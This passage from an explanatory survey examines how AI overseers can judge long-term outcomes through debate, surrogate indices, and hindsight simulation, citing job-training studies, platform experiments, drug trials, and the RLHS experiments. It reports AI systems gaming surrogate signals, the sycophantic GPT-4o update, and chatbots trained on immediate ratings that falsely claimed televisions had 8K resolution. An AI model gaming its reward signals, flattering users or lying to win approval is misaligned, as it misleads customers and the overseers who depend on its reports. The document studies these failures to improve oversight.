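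$$\rho\,\varepsilon$$

where a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to turn out wrong, so $\rho = 4$. An argument that needs all of its 10,000 steps has a $\rho$ of 10,000. The system's thousand details are in between. If 521 of 1,001 details favour a grant, 21 reversals would change the verdict, so $\rho$ is about 25.

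Stability affects the amount of training needed as well as the outcome. The number of debates needed before the training signal becomes noticeable grows in proportion to $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that factor is 64 when $\rho$ is 4 and 15,625 when $\rho$ is 25. If every argument the prover can find for a true conclusion is unstable, the protocol rejects the conclusion. A grant that looks good only because of hundreds of weak pieces of evidence might lose for this reason, even if it is the better grant.

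A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected a mistake in the definition of stability that had undermined the main result in an earlier version. The paper is purely theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that the corrected protocol works in training.

Forecasts face a deeper limit in the protocol's final round, which compares the estimator's probability with a human judgement of one small claim. The judge can check whether the mouse study had a control group, but a judgement about whether ministries will buy the drug is itself a forecast. For a claim like that, the theorem ensures at most that the result fits what people believe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human judgement among the problems their protocol leaves open.

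### More reasoning about the future

Longer reasoning helps little when a model lacks a fact, even if the fact is already public. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) varied how long 14 models reasoned before answering factual questions without looking anything up. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions, GPT-5's score stayed at about 52% even when its reasoning was ten times as long. Two Gemini 2.5 models improved by more than five points, mainly because they often failed to finish reasoning when the limit on its length was low. These questions test recall rather than forecasting, but the officer's assistants would likewise lack a fact if donors had an unpublished agreement.

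Few experiments have tested discussion between models on real forecasts. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament to groups of three models. Each model made a forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and revised its own. Schneider and Schramm scored the groups by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened (lower is better). When three different models had the same background information, discussion reduced the loss from 0.501 to 0.481. This is like raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%.

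Discussion didn't help groups of three copies of the same model. Their loss rose slightly, from 0.525 to 0.545, which could be chance. Iterated amplification in its original form relies on copies of one model, so discussion among an officer's assistants may add little. Extra background information also made no detectable difference, perhaps because the summaries left out what mattered. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether discussion helps when each assistant has different evidence.

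The clearest evidence of what new observations add comes from *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time and asked AI agents 330 questions about events in those months. The agents could search the articles published so far and revise their forecasts whenever they liked. They had to propose the possible answers themselves, so guessing would rarely succeed. The best agent, which used GPT 5.5, gave its highest probability to the right answer 25% of the time. Several others scored worse than they would have by making no forecast.

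The agents already ran at maximum reasoning effort, and all of them became more accurate as more news arrived over the days. But running for longer also led some agents to treat conclusions in their own earlier notes as established facts and become overconfident. An overseer that reasons through 10,000 steps about a malaria drug would have many more notes of its own to rely on, and no news from year fifteen to check them against.

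## Can an overseer learn from outcomes that arrive late?

Late outcomes can teach an overseer which kinds of action work, but they arrive too slowly to correct a system while it is still in use. The main shortcut is to learn from past cases how well an early sign predicts the final outcome. This works well while new actions resemble the old ones, but it can fail badly when a system finds a new way to produce the sign.

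### Three corrections in thirty years

Suppose the research funder stops forecasting and scores each grant only on its results, and the results take ten years instead of fifteen. The first results arrive in year 10, and the funder corrects the system. In year 20 it sees what the corrected system achieved and corrects it again, and in year 30 it sees whether the second correction helped. The funder gets three rounds of feedback in thirty years, whereas a system whose scores came back the next day could get nearly 11,000.

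Making more grants would give the funder more data, but it wouldn't let the funder test its lessons any sooner. With 10,000 grants per decade instead of 300, it would know somewhat more precisely what went wrong in the first ten years. If it made grants every year, results would arrive every year from year 10 onwards. But a lesson learned in year 10 can only change later grants, and their results won't arrive before year 20.

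The number of rounds matters because training tends to expose an overseer's mistakes one at a time. Suppose the officer overrates proposals that mention young researchers and, to a lesser degree, proposals that name a hospital partner. The system learns to favour the first kind because the officer overrates it more. When those grants disappoint in year 10, the officer stops overrating them and the system turns to proposals with hospital partners, a mistake the officer discovers in year 20. The funder could speed this up by choosing some grants at random, so that the first decade's results test many of the officer's beliefs at once. The funder would miss some good grants that way, and the results still couldn't reveal a mistake about a kind of proposal that nobody has yet submitted.

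Each round of outcomes also arrives after the system it concerns has been replaced. Ten-year results that arrived in 2026 would concern decisions from 2016, before the first large language models. They would not show whether a current system games its scores, but they could be good evidence about grants. An overseer might learn, for example, that mouse studies without control groups rarely led to a drug, which is useful whoever recommended them. Late outcomes are therefore more useful for improving the overseer's forecasts than for rewarding the system directly. However, the archive covers only grants that were made. A funder that always turned down small universities has no record of what they would have done with the money, so it has to guess when a new system recommends funding one.

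### How credit reaches early decisions

A standard way to trace a late reward back to the decisions behind it is temporal-difference learning, in which the learner keeps a running forecast of the final result and credits each decision with the change in the forecast that follows it. If $V(s)$ is the forecast at stage $s$, and $s'$ is the next stage, the credit is

$$\delta = V(s') - V(s)$$

The learner then moves $V(s)$ a small step in the direction of $\delta$. At the last stage, the actual result replaces $V(s')$.

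Suppose half of the funder's new grants produce a good laboratory result by year 5, 40% of those pass a clinical trial by year 10, and 60% of those lead to a treatment in use by year 15. The forecast for a new grant is

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.12$$

A good laboratory result raises the forecast to 0.24 and a bad one lowers it to 0. The overseer can therefore give the decisions of the first five years a reward of $+0.12$ or $-0.12$ in year 5, without waiting for year 15.

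The funder can learn these three rates in five years by following new, five-year-old and ten-year-old grants side by side, rather than one group for fifteen years. If each stage lasted a month, it would need only a month. Christiano has mentioned a version of this for AI training, in which a model learns to predict what its own judgement will be a minute later.

The saving depends on the old grants being a good guide to the new ones, but the forecast of 0.24 came from grants that a different system, or a person, had chosen. Suppose a new system recommends laboratories that test only the easiest compounds, which are much less likely to pass a trial. The laboratories report good results by year 5, and the system receives its $+0.12$. The funder will not see the problem until the trials fail in year 10.

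*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a real system that learned from a delayed result in this way. *The Boston Globe* wanted to know which digital subscribers to offer a discount. A discount costs money immediately and pays off only if the subscriber stays, so the researchers used early behaviour to predict each subscriber's revenue over eighteen months, and trained the targeting rule on that prediction. After eighteen months, they compared the predicted effect of the discounts with the real one. The two were indistinguishable when the prediction used more than the first month of data. A rule trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the newspaper's existing practice.

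The researchers also compared their rule with one trained on the actual eighteen-month revenue. The two rules led to similar results, but Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that this comparison had little statistical power, so it could have missed a real difference.

### Learning what an early sign is worth

The prediction in the newspaper study is an example of a surrogate index, a method Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) set out formally in *The Surrogate Index*. It combines two sets of data. The first covers past cases, where researchers know the early signs and the final outcome but not who received the programme. The second comes from a new experiment, where they know who received the programme and what the early signs were, but the final outcome hasn't happened yet.

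Let $S$ be the early signs, $X$ what was known about each person beforehand, and $Y$ the final outcome. The index is the average outcome of past cases with the same signs and the same background:

$$m(s,x) = E[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

The researchers calculate this number for everyone in the new experiment. If chance decided who received the programme, its estimated long-run effect is the difference between the two groups' averages:

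$$\hat\tau = E[\,m(S,X) \mid \text{programme}\,] - E[\,m(S,X) \mid \text{no programme}\,]$$

One of the paper's examples is smaller school classes, with test scores as the signs and high school graduation as the outcome. Suppose that in past records, each extra point in mathematics is associated with a graduation rate 0.4 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 0.6 percentage points higher. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the estimated effect on graduation is $0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 3 = 3.8$ percentage points.

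The estimate is right only if two conditions hold in addition to random assignment. Surrogacy means that once the signs are known, knowing who received the programme does not improve the prediction of the outcome. Smaller classes would violate it if they also taught children to cooperate, and cooperation raised graduation rates without affecting test scores. Comparability means that the signs predict the outcome in the same way in the past cases and in the new experiment. If employers and universities have since stopped caring about mathematics, the old figure of 0.4 is out of date.

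Surrogacy can fail even if the programme's whole effect passes through the signs. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this happens when something hidden affects both the signs and the outcome. For example, a laboratory's quality affects both its early papers and its chances of discovering treatments. If a grant pays for a professional writer, the laboratory will publish more papers without becoming better at finding treatments, and the index will overestimate the grant's effect. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the method to such cases.

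### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. In Riverside, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed them for nine years. The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over those 36 quarters. Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's later results and estimated the nine-year effect from its first few quarters, using 13,725 people from three other places as the past cases.

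| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

With six quarters of data, assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points, nearly twice the true effect, because the programme's effect faded. The index gave 6.1 because it used data from the other places, where people who found work early often lost it again. With only one quarter of data, the index's estimate was less than a fifth of the true effect.

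The result is impressive, but the test was easier than the funder's problem. The first six quarters are part of the nine-year average, and almost a third of the programme's total effect had happened by the end of them, whereas no part of a cure has happened when a laboratory publishes its first paper. Athey and colleagues could also tell that six quarters were enough only because they had all 36. An overseer that stopped after one quarter would have had no warning that its estimate was far too low.

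With the full data, they could also check the two conditions. After six quarters, knowing who had been in the programme added almost nothing to the prediction of later employment, so surrogacy roughly held. Comparability did not hold, because people in Riverside ended up with employment about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same background and the same first six quarters, a difference of three standard errors. The estimate was still close to the truth.

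Someone deciding after six quarters could not have run these checks, because the data available then could not test the two conditions. The same data would have been compatible with any effect between $-18.6$ and $+12.4$ points without assuming surrogacy, and between $-7.6$ and $+19.4$ points without assuming comparability. The index's standard error was 0.6 points, half that of the real nine-year estimate, but it measures only the uncertainty that remains if both conditions hold.

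Athey and colleagues propose a public library of surrogate indices, which would record the smallest set of early signs that matched the long-run results of each kind of programme. This would help with job training, where many similar programmes exist. But Bernard, Lee and Wang found that such predictions tend to be too low, so the errors may not cancel out.

### Experiments on online platforms

Online platforms have much more practice at this than governments, because a large platform runs tens of thousands of randomised experiments a year. Most last a few weeks, although the companies care about results over quarters or years. Sigerson and colleagues wrote up what 26 workshop participants from 15 platforms and four universities had learned. The participants largely agreed that a change's effect rarely reverses direction between the short and long run, although its size often changes. Microsoft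 reported that it could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

Netflix's A/B tests give an idea of how good decisions based on early signs can be. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared launch decisions based on a two-week surrogate index with decisions based on two months of results. The two-month results supported 79% of the launches that would have been made using the index. But the index identified only 65% of the changes that the two-month results supported launching. Netflix would need to run about 53% more short experiments to find as many good changes, which may be worthwhile because each takes a quarter of the time.

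The exceptions are the most relevant to an overseer. When Facebook removed several quality filters from some users' feeds, including its filter against clickbait, those users were more active by most measures after one month, but less active than other users after two years. When YouTube ranked trashy and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken the comparison group's. In both experiments, a system trained on the first month's results would have learned to show people more low-quality content.

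These results also come from outcomes that build up gradually, such as time spent on a website. The participants found that the short-run version of a measure is often hard to beat as a surrogate for the long-run version, but works poorly for rare, one-off events such as a travel booking, and a successful drug is also an event of this kind.

### Drugs that improved the sign and killed patients

In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. By March 1989 its doctors had recruited 2,309 patients, and one of three drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. The trial randomly assigned these 1,727 patients to receive either the drug or a placebo.

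Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%), according to *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count, as reported in NEJM Journal Watch, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

A drug had reduced extra heartbeats in every patient in the main trial. An overseer that scored treatments by their effect on extra heartbeats would have approved of both drugs, and more heartbeat data would only have made it more confident. Earlier patients with more extra beats were more likely to die, but having few extra beats naturally is different from having them suppressed by a drug. These two drugs also did something else that killed people, and the investigators did not know what it was.

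The trial also shows how hard it is to know where a late result applies. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied the finding too broadly, because the trial covered a narrow, high-risk group of heart attack survivors and doctors now avoid flecainide in patients with quite different heart conditions. An overseer that learned from the trial could make the same mistake and underrate a drug for patients it would help.

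The deaths came quickly enough for a ten-month trial to reveal them. If the drugs had taken fifteen years to cause harm, doctors would have prescribed them for that long based on their effect on heartbeats.

### Cancer drugs approved on early signs

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used its accelerated approval pathway to let drugs for serious diseases onto the market based on early signs such as tumour shrinkage, provided that the company then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 uses of cancer drugs approved this way between 2012 and 2020. By November 2024, the FDA had converted 51 to regular approval, 16 were off the market, and 23 were still waiting for confirmation.

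Trials had shown that 27 of the 90 uses lengthened patients' lives and had found no such benefit for 30. Whether the other 33 did was still unknown. Among the uses with an answer, the early sign had correctly predicted longer survival slightly less than half the time. Results for an overlapping set of drugs are similar. *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a news release from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports that 43% of 46 drugs approved between 2013 and 2017 had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials after more than five years, although the FDA had converted 63% of them to regular approval.

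Waiting would also have harmed some patients. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, about 76,000 additional years of life, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion. Three of the approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. Acting on a sign that is wrong half the time can be worthwhile if the benefits are large enough when it is right, but a system that learned from the sign alone could not tell those three approvals from the rest.

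An overseer that waits for the confirmatory trials also tends to see successes before failures. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer uses that moved from accelerated to regular approval, and found that those with a high clinical benefit made that move faster. Suppose half of 100 drugs work, and trials take three years for those that work and six for the others. An overseer that updates its forecasts in year 4 will have seen 50 successes and no failures. It should treat a missing result as mild evidence of failure instead of leaving the case out.

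Some outcomes will never arrive because nobody is required to collect them. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports on a study of 385 cancer drug approvals. Trials that mainly measured survival accounted for 40% of approvals between 2006 and 2010 but only 18.7% between 2021 and 2025. Over the same period, the share based on response rate, which measures tumour shrinkage, rose from 10% to 42.6%. Most recent approvals based on surrogates (measures that stand in for survival) were regular ones, which lack the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval requires. More approvals therefore rest on a surrogate with no required follow-up, and an overseer trained on the record will have fewer survival results to learn from.

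### New routes to the same sign

The heart drugs, the clickbait and the professional writer each broke the link between sign and outcome by changing the sign in a way that was rare or absent in the past cases. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. People click on informative advertisements because they want the product, so clicks predict sales. A clickbait advertisement raises clicks without making anyone want the product, so clicks no longer predict sales. Whether a sign is a good surrogate therefore depends on the action, and no sign is a good surrogate for every action.

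People usually break the link between a surrogate and the outcome by accident, but an optimising system will tend to find ways to break it because it is rewarded for moving the surrogate. Suppose the funder's archive shows that each extra paper by year three goes with a 2-point higher chance of a treatment. A system could learn to recommend applicants who split one result into five papers, which would add 8 points to each grant's predicted chance of a treatment without improving the actual chance. A workshop participant described a similar problem on a platform. Engagement after 7 days might predict engagement after 60 days in past experiments, but stop predicting it once someone raises the 7-day figure by sending every user a notification every seven days.

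Past cases give little warning of this. Suppose one possible action in 1,000 strongly raises the surrogate without improving the long-run outcome. A check of 100 past actions would include none of these about 90% of the time, so the surrogate would look sound. A system that tries 10,000 actions will come across about ten of them, and training will favour them because they score so well. In the funder's case, each one would take a ten-year round to discover.

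Using several signs makes the surrogate harder to game. Athey and colleagues suggest adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the number of clicks, because clickbait is less likely to raise both. Likewise, a system that has learned to produce more papers may find it harder to increase independent replications as well. But Sigerson and colleagues note that learning to combine signs into an index purely from experiments takes at least as many long-run experiments as there are signs, and that many companies have too few.

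Long-run experiments have weaknesses of their own. Teams usually stop a test early if the effect is very good or very bad, so the tests that run for years tend to have moderate effects, and an overseer learns least about the extreme actions that optimisation is likely to find. Companies also keep changing a product while they test it, so a two-year result describes a series of versions, possibly none of them still in use. Sigerson and colleagues still conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, since even a few can expose a bad surrogate.

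An overseer can also examine the route. The workshop participants thought it reasonable for managers to adjust an estimate when they know how a new experiment differs from the old ones. An amplified officer could do this for every grant by asking an assistant to check whether the five papers contain five findings. This is a better use of assistants than refining the index, because the papers already exist and the index cannot improve until more outcomes arrive. The check works only for routes that the assistants can recognise, and the doctors in the heart trial did not recognise theirs even though they saw the patients directly.

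### From short tasks to long ones

Developers could train a system on tasks with quick results, instead of attaching a value to early signs, and hope that what it learns carries over to long tasks. This approach was central to Christiano's 2021 argument with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had criticised Christiano's story about easily measured goals. Ngo expected developers to train systems this way and saw little reason for such systems to favour measurable goals.

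Christiano asked whether we shouldn't expect a system that predicts well over 1, 10 and 100 minutes to predict fairly well over 1,000. Ngo accepted that prediction might be a special case, because the task stays much the same as the horizon grows, whereas most other tasks change completely. Reducing reported crime over the next ten minutes might mean sending a patrol car, which has very little to do with reducing it over ten years. Christiano replied that the short versions of such tasks are nearly useless, so developers will push towards longer ones. He added that a task long enough to be worth automating already involves preparing for the future, as still longer tasks do.

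If Christiano is right about prediction, an overseer could learn a lot from a small amount of late data. He expected a model trained on one-day forecasts to do badly at first over 10 or 100 days, then improve greatly with a moderate amount of further training at those lengths. The funder's 5,000 old grants would be far too few to teach a system forecasting from scratch, but they might be enough to adapt a forecaster already trained on millions of short-term questions.

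Ngo thought that trial and error over a year or more would always be a weak force because it is so slow, and that people have optimised nearly everything through deliberate design plus days or weeks of experiment. If each round takes ten years, for example, there are only three rounds in thirty years. Ngo saw this slowness as a reason to trust checks after deployment.

The two also disagreed about which aims a model would carry over to longer tasks. Ngo argued that a model learns what people want from it early in training, perhaps before it has any concept of a rating, so following instructions is the more natural aim to carry over. Christiano answered that models already respond to quirks of the rating process. He described a favourable case in which developers train on people's evaluations after a week, check the system against evaluations after a year, and care about evaluations after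 a century. Even then, he saw a significant chance that the system would pass the one-year check and fail later. He also doubted that anyone could test which training methods produce the right aim, since the wrong one would look just as good for a long time.

Ngo ended the exchange more sympathetic to Christiano's argument, and both saw how aims carry over as the central unanswered question. The experiments on platforms and job training don't answer it, because they tested whether early signs predict later results, not what a trained system would pursue. They also extended the horizon only modestly. The Netflix experiments went from two weeks to two months and the job-training study from six quarters to 36, while going from one month to the funder's fifteen years would multiply the horizon by 180. Developers could start Christiano's comparison of one week with one year today and have an answer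 by the end of 2027, but a fifteen-year version started now would finish in 2041.

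## Can simulated outcomes replace waiting?

Simulated outcomes can replace waiting for one purpose, stopping an AI system from earning reward by raising false hopes. They are themselves forecasts, so they cannot replace waiting as a source of knowledge about the future. The method has worked for advice on purchases, where the relevant facts were fixed before the conversation began, but nobody has yet shown that it works for effects that take years.

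### Ratings that reward hope

People who rate advice as soon as they receive it are rating the results they expect, so training on their ratings favours advice that makes them expect good results. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

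OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, most of which arrive before anyone knows how the advice worked out, so it missed much the same things as the new reward signal.

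OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is hard because someone has to wait for long-term satisfaction or predict it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting reply is fine on its own and would earn a good rating, but over several weeks the replies can put off an honest look at the situation. Ratings of individual replies don't capture that harm. Anderson and colleagues suggest either following up with consenting users days or weeks later, which provides real but delayed feedback, or training a model to predict how a conversation will turn out from part of it.

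### Moving the forecast away from the customer

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which an evaluator rates advice only after seeing its simulated consequences. A world model, which predicts what will happen after an action, simulates those consequences.

Let $s$ be the facts that matter, such as which televisions have 8K resolution, and let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after talking to a chatbot. $EU(s,z)$ is the benefit the customer can expect if the facts are $s$ and the customer acts on $z$. The foresight value averages this benefit over what the customer now believes, $b(s \mid z)$:

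$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s,z)\right]$$

The hindsight value averages the same benefit over what the world model believes, $P_W(s)$:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim P_W}\left[EU(s,z)\right]$$

The customer's state of mind still affects the hindsight value, because it determines what the customer buys, and a chatbot should score higher for advice that leads to a better purchase. But the chatbot's claims must not change the simulated facts. If the chatbot says that a television has 8K resolution, the simulated television must not gain it. To prevent this, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

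In one of their examples, a customer insists on 8K and none of the three televisions on offer has it. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The chatbot receives a full list of the televisions' features, which the customer cannot see.
2. A simulated customer asks two versions of the chatbot which televisions have 8K, and decides after each conversation whether to buy one.
3. The world model simulates what the customer finds out after any purchase, for example that the screen is only 4K.
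4. With this knowledge, the simulated customer picks the version that gave better service.
5. Training adjusts the chatbot towards the kind of answer that the customer picked.

Ordinary training on immediate feedback leaves out step 3. The chatbot trained that way told the customer that two of the televisions had 8K, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did.

A few numbers show why. Liang and colleagues score a purchase at $-1$ if the product lacks the required feature, and buying nothing at 0. A product that has the feature scores the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable one scores 1. Suppose the false claim leaves the customer 95% sure of getting 8K at the best price. On the spot, the customer expects

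$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.9$$

An honest answer leads the customer to buy nothing and scores 0, so immediate feedback favours the lie. After a simulated purchase reveals that the screen is 4K, the lie scores $-1$ and the honest answer still scores 0.

The world model doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. If it assigns probability $w$ to the television having 8K, the lie scores $2w - 1$ on average. With a poor world model that sets $w$ at 0.2, the lie still scores $-0.6$. The average score is positive only if $w$ is above one half, and the chatbot cannot raise $w$ by talking to the customer.

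### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested the method on online shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each scenario offered three options, described by a price and eight features. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. The larger Llama-3.1-70B served as both the customer and the world model in the main experiments. The team collected 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for each setting.

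Training on immediate feedback made simulated customers happier while their purchases got worse. In one shopping experiment, the average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from $-1$ to 1, while the average purchase scored $-0.71$. Since no purchase can score below $-1$, at least 71% of the customers bought something that failed their requirement. Hindsight training lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised the average purchase score to $+0.18$. When the world model was the small chatbot's own model, the purchase score was still $+0.12$, which fits the argument that a mediocre forecaster can be good enough if the chatbot cannot influence it.

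The team then recruited 200 people. Half talked to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half to one trained with hindsight. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

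| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, so nobody could have used those ratings to tell them apart. Once people knew the result, the average rating fell by more than a point for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and hardly changed for the other.

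The improvement from hindsight training carried over to other tasks. The hindsight version of Llama-3-8B, trained only on shopping conversations, averaged 0.50 on tests for made-up facts, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reused the models trained on immediate feedback and found further evidence that such training makes a model's answers more indifferent to the truth.

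However, the study was artificial. People spent about five minutes on it, received their requirement from the researchers, and never owned the television. The researchers also tested the simulated customer in only ten scenarios. It preferred the same store as the majority of 30 people in all ten, which is encouraging, but a simulator that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still get ten out of ten about once in twenty tries.

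Hindsight training still left the chatbot able to mislead customers. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at \$950 and \$770. The chatbot called the \$950 one the only option that met the requirement. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable, so the simulated outcome gave no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues attribute this failure to the limited hindsight they used in most experiments, which reveals nothing about the products the customer didn't buy. They also tested a version that reveals everything, but a research funder would find it hard to copy because nobody learns what the rejected proposals would have achieved.

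### A simulated outcome is still a forecast

Suppose the programme officer replaces their own forecasts with a simulator that plays out each grant for fifteen years. If the simulator uses the officer's mistaken estimate that only 14% of risky grants succeed, risky grants will succeed in about 140 of every 1,000 simulations, and the system will learn to avoid them just as it did under the officer's own scores.

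Running more simulations brings their average closer to the simulator's expected outcome, which may differ from what will happen, so it cannot beat the best forecast that today's information allows. The television chatbot avoided this limit because whether the set had 8K was already settled on the day of the sale. Whether ministries will buy a drug in year twelve is not yet settled on the day of the grant.

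With immediate feedback, the person the system has just been talking to makes the forecast, and the system can earn reward by misleading them. Hindsight simulation instead takes the forecast from a world model that hasn't been given the conversation. This helps an amplified overseer, because one of the main dangers of scoring by forecast is that the overseer mistakes a convincing imitation for good work.

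The gain is harder to keep over long periods. The world model in the shopping experiment needed only one input, which television the customer had bought. To simulate a fifteen-year research programme, it needs a description of what the programme will do, and if the AI system wrote that plan, any exaggeration in it can bias the simulation. An independent assistant could write a neutral summary, but the system might then learn to influence the assistant.

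Liang and colleagues also analysed how far ahead a simulation has to look. If the customer discounts each later step by a factor $\gamma$, and the reward in any one step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, then stopping after $N$ steps changes the estimated difference between two chatbots by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

A few simulated steps are enough for a television. For a funder that discounts each year by 5%, a simulation that stops after fifteen years could miss up to 44% of the largest possible difference, and it would have to run for 58 years to bring that below 5%. The formula covers only the years left out, not mistakes in the simulated years, which are likely to grow as the simulation gets longer. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

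### Looking further ahead

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates outcomes further into the future than the other follow-ups. A language model reads a piece of advice and lists events that could follow from it, then events that could follow from those. It labels each event with a timescale of days, months or years, and rates its likelihood and severity as low, medium or high. It then writes the reactions of the people affected. The advising model uses these events and reactions to revise its answer, and training teaches it to give the revised answer straight away.

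GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the rewritten answers to ones produced by a debate among models in 54% to 92% of cases, depending on the benchmark. But it rated the answers without waiting for any outcomes, so the results show only that the advice looked safer to the judge. They don't test whether the predicted events would have happened. The only check against history uses the Volkswagen emissions scandal. An engineer asks for software that detects an emissions test and adjusts the engine, and the model at first helps. After the simulation predicts investigations and a public outcry, the model advises against the software. The scenario leaves out names and dates, but a model trained long after the scandal became public in 2015 may still have recognised it.

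About 72% of the errors Sun and colleagues found in the projected chains were events that didn't follow causally from earlier ones. They acknowledge that the method doesn't model the chains' uncertainty. An overseer needs to know how likely each chain is, because a 2% risk and a 60% risk of the same disaster call for different scores.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, built a small model that does give probabilities. They replayed saved moments from negotiations and other conversations 50 times each with the same action, so that the model could learn how often each response occurred. In their example, a seller chooses between two prices. The buyer has a 60% chance of accepting \$90 and a 90% chance of accepting \$80, so the offers are worth \$54 and \$72 on average. A model that predicts only the most likely response expects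 the buyer to accept either offer, and recommends \$90. The new model gave the best average result on 13 of 15 measures. However, language models played the other parties in both training and testing, and the simulations stopped at the end of the conversation.

Other simulators cover longer periods. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 days of a person's work and life, including delayed results of earlier actions, and propose using such simulations to train assistants. Their evaluator found more meaningful storylines and fewer near-repeated actions than in simulations from four simpler methods. Both results suggest a coherent story, but a coherent story can still be a poor forecast.

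Comparisons with real behaviour suggest that simulations are accurate only over short horizons. *ShopMind* (2026) compared simulated shoppers with records from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Looking two steps ahead made the simulation considerably more realistic, but looking further helped little and slightly worsened several measures, perhaps because errors accumulate. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) concludes that using language models to simulate studies that follow the same people for years remains an unsolved problem.

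A company could instead simulate only the early signs and use a surrogate to predict long-run results from them. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that this stacks one surrogate on another, because simulated clicks stand in for real clicks, which stand in for later results. Suppose simulated clicks correlate at 0.8 with real clicks, and real clicks correlate at 0.6 with sales two years later. If the relationships are linear and simulated clicks are linked to sales only through real clicks, the correlation between simulated clicks and sales is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$.

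### Learning to please the simulator

Keeping the conversation out of the world model stops a system from getting a good simulated result through what it says, but the system can still find actions whose results the world model predicts wrongly.

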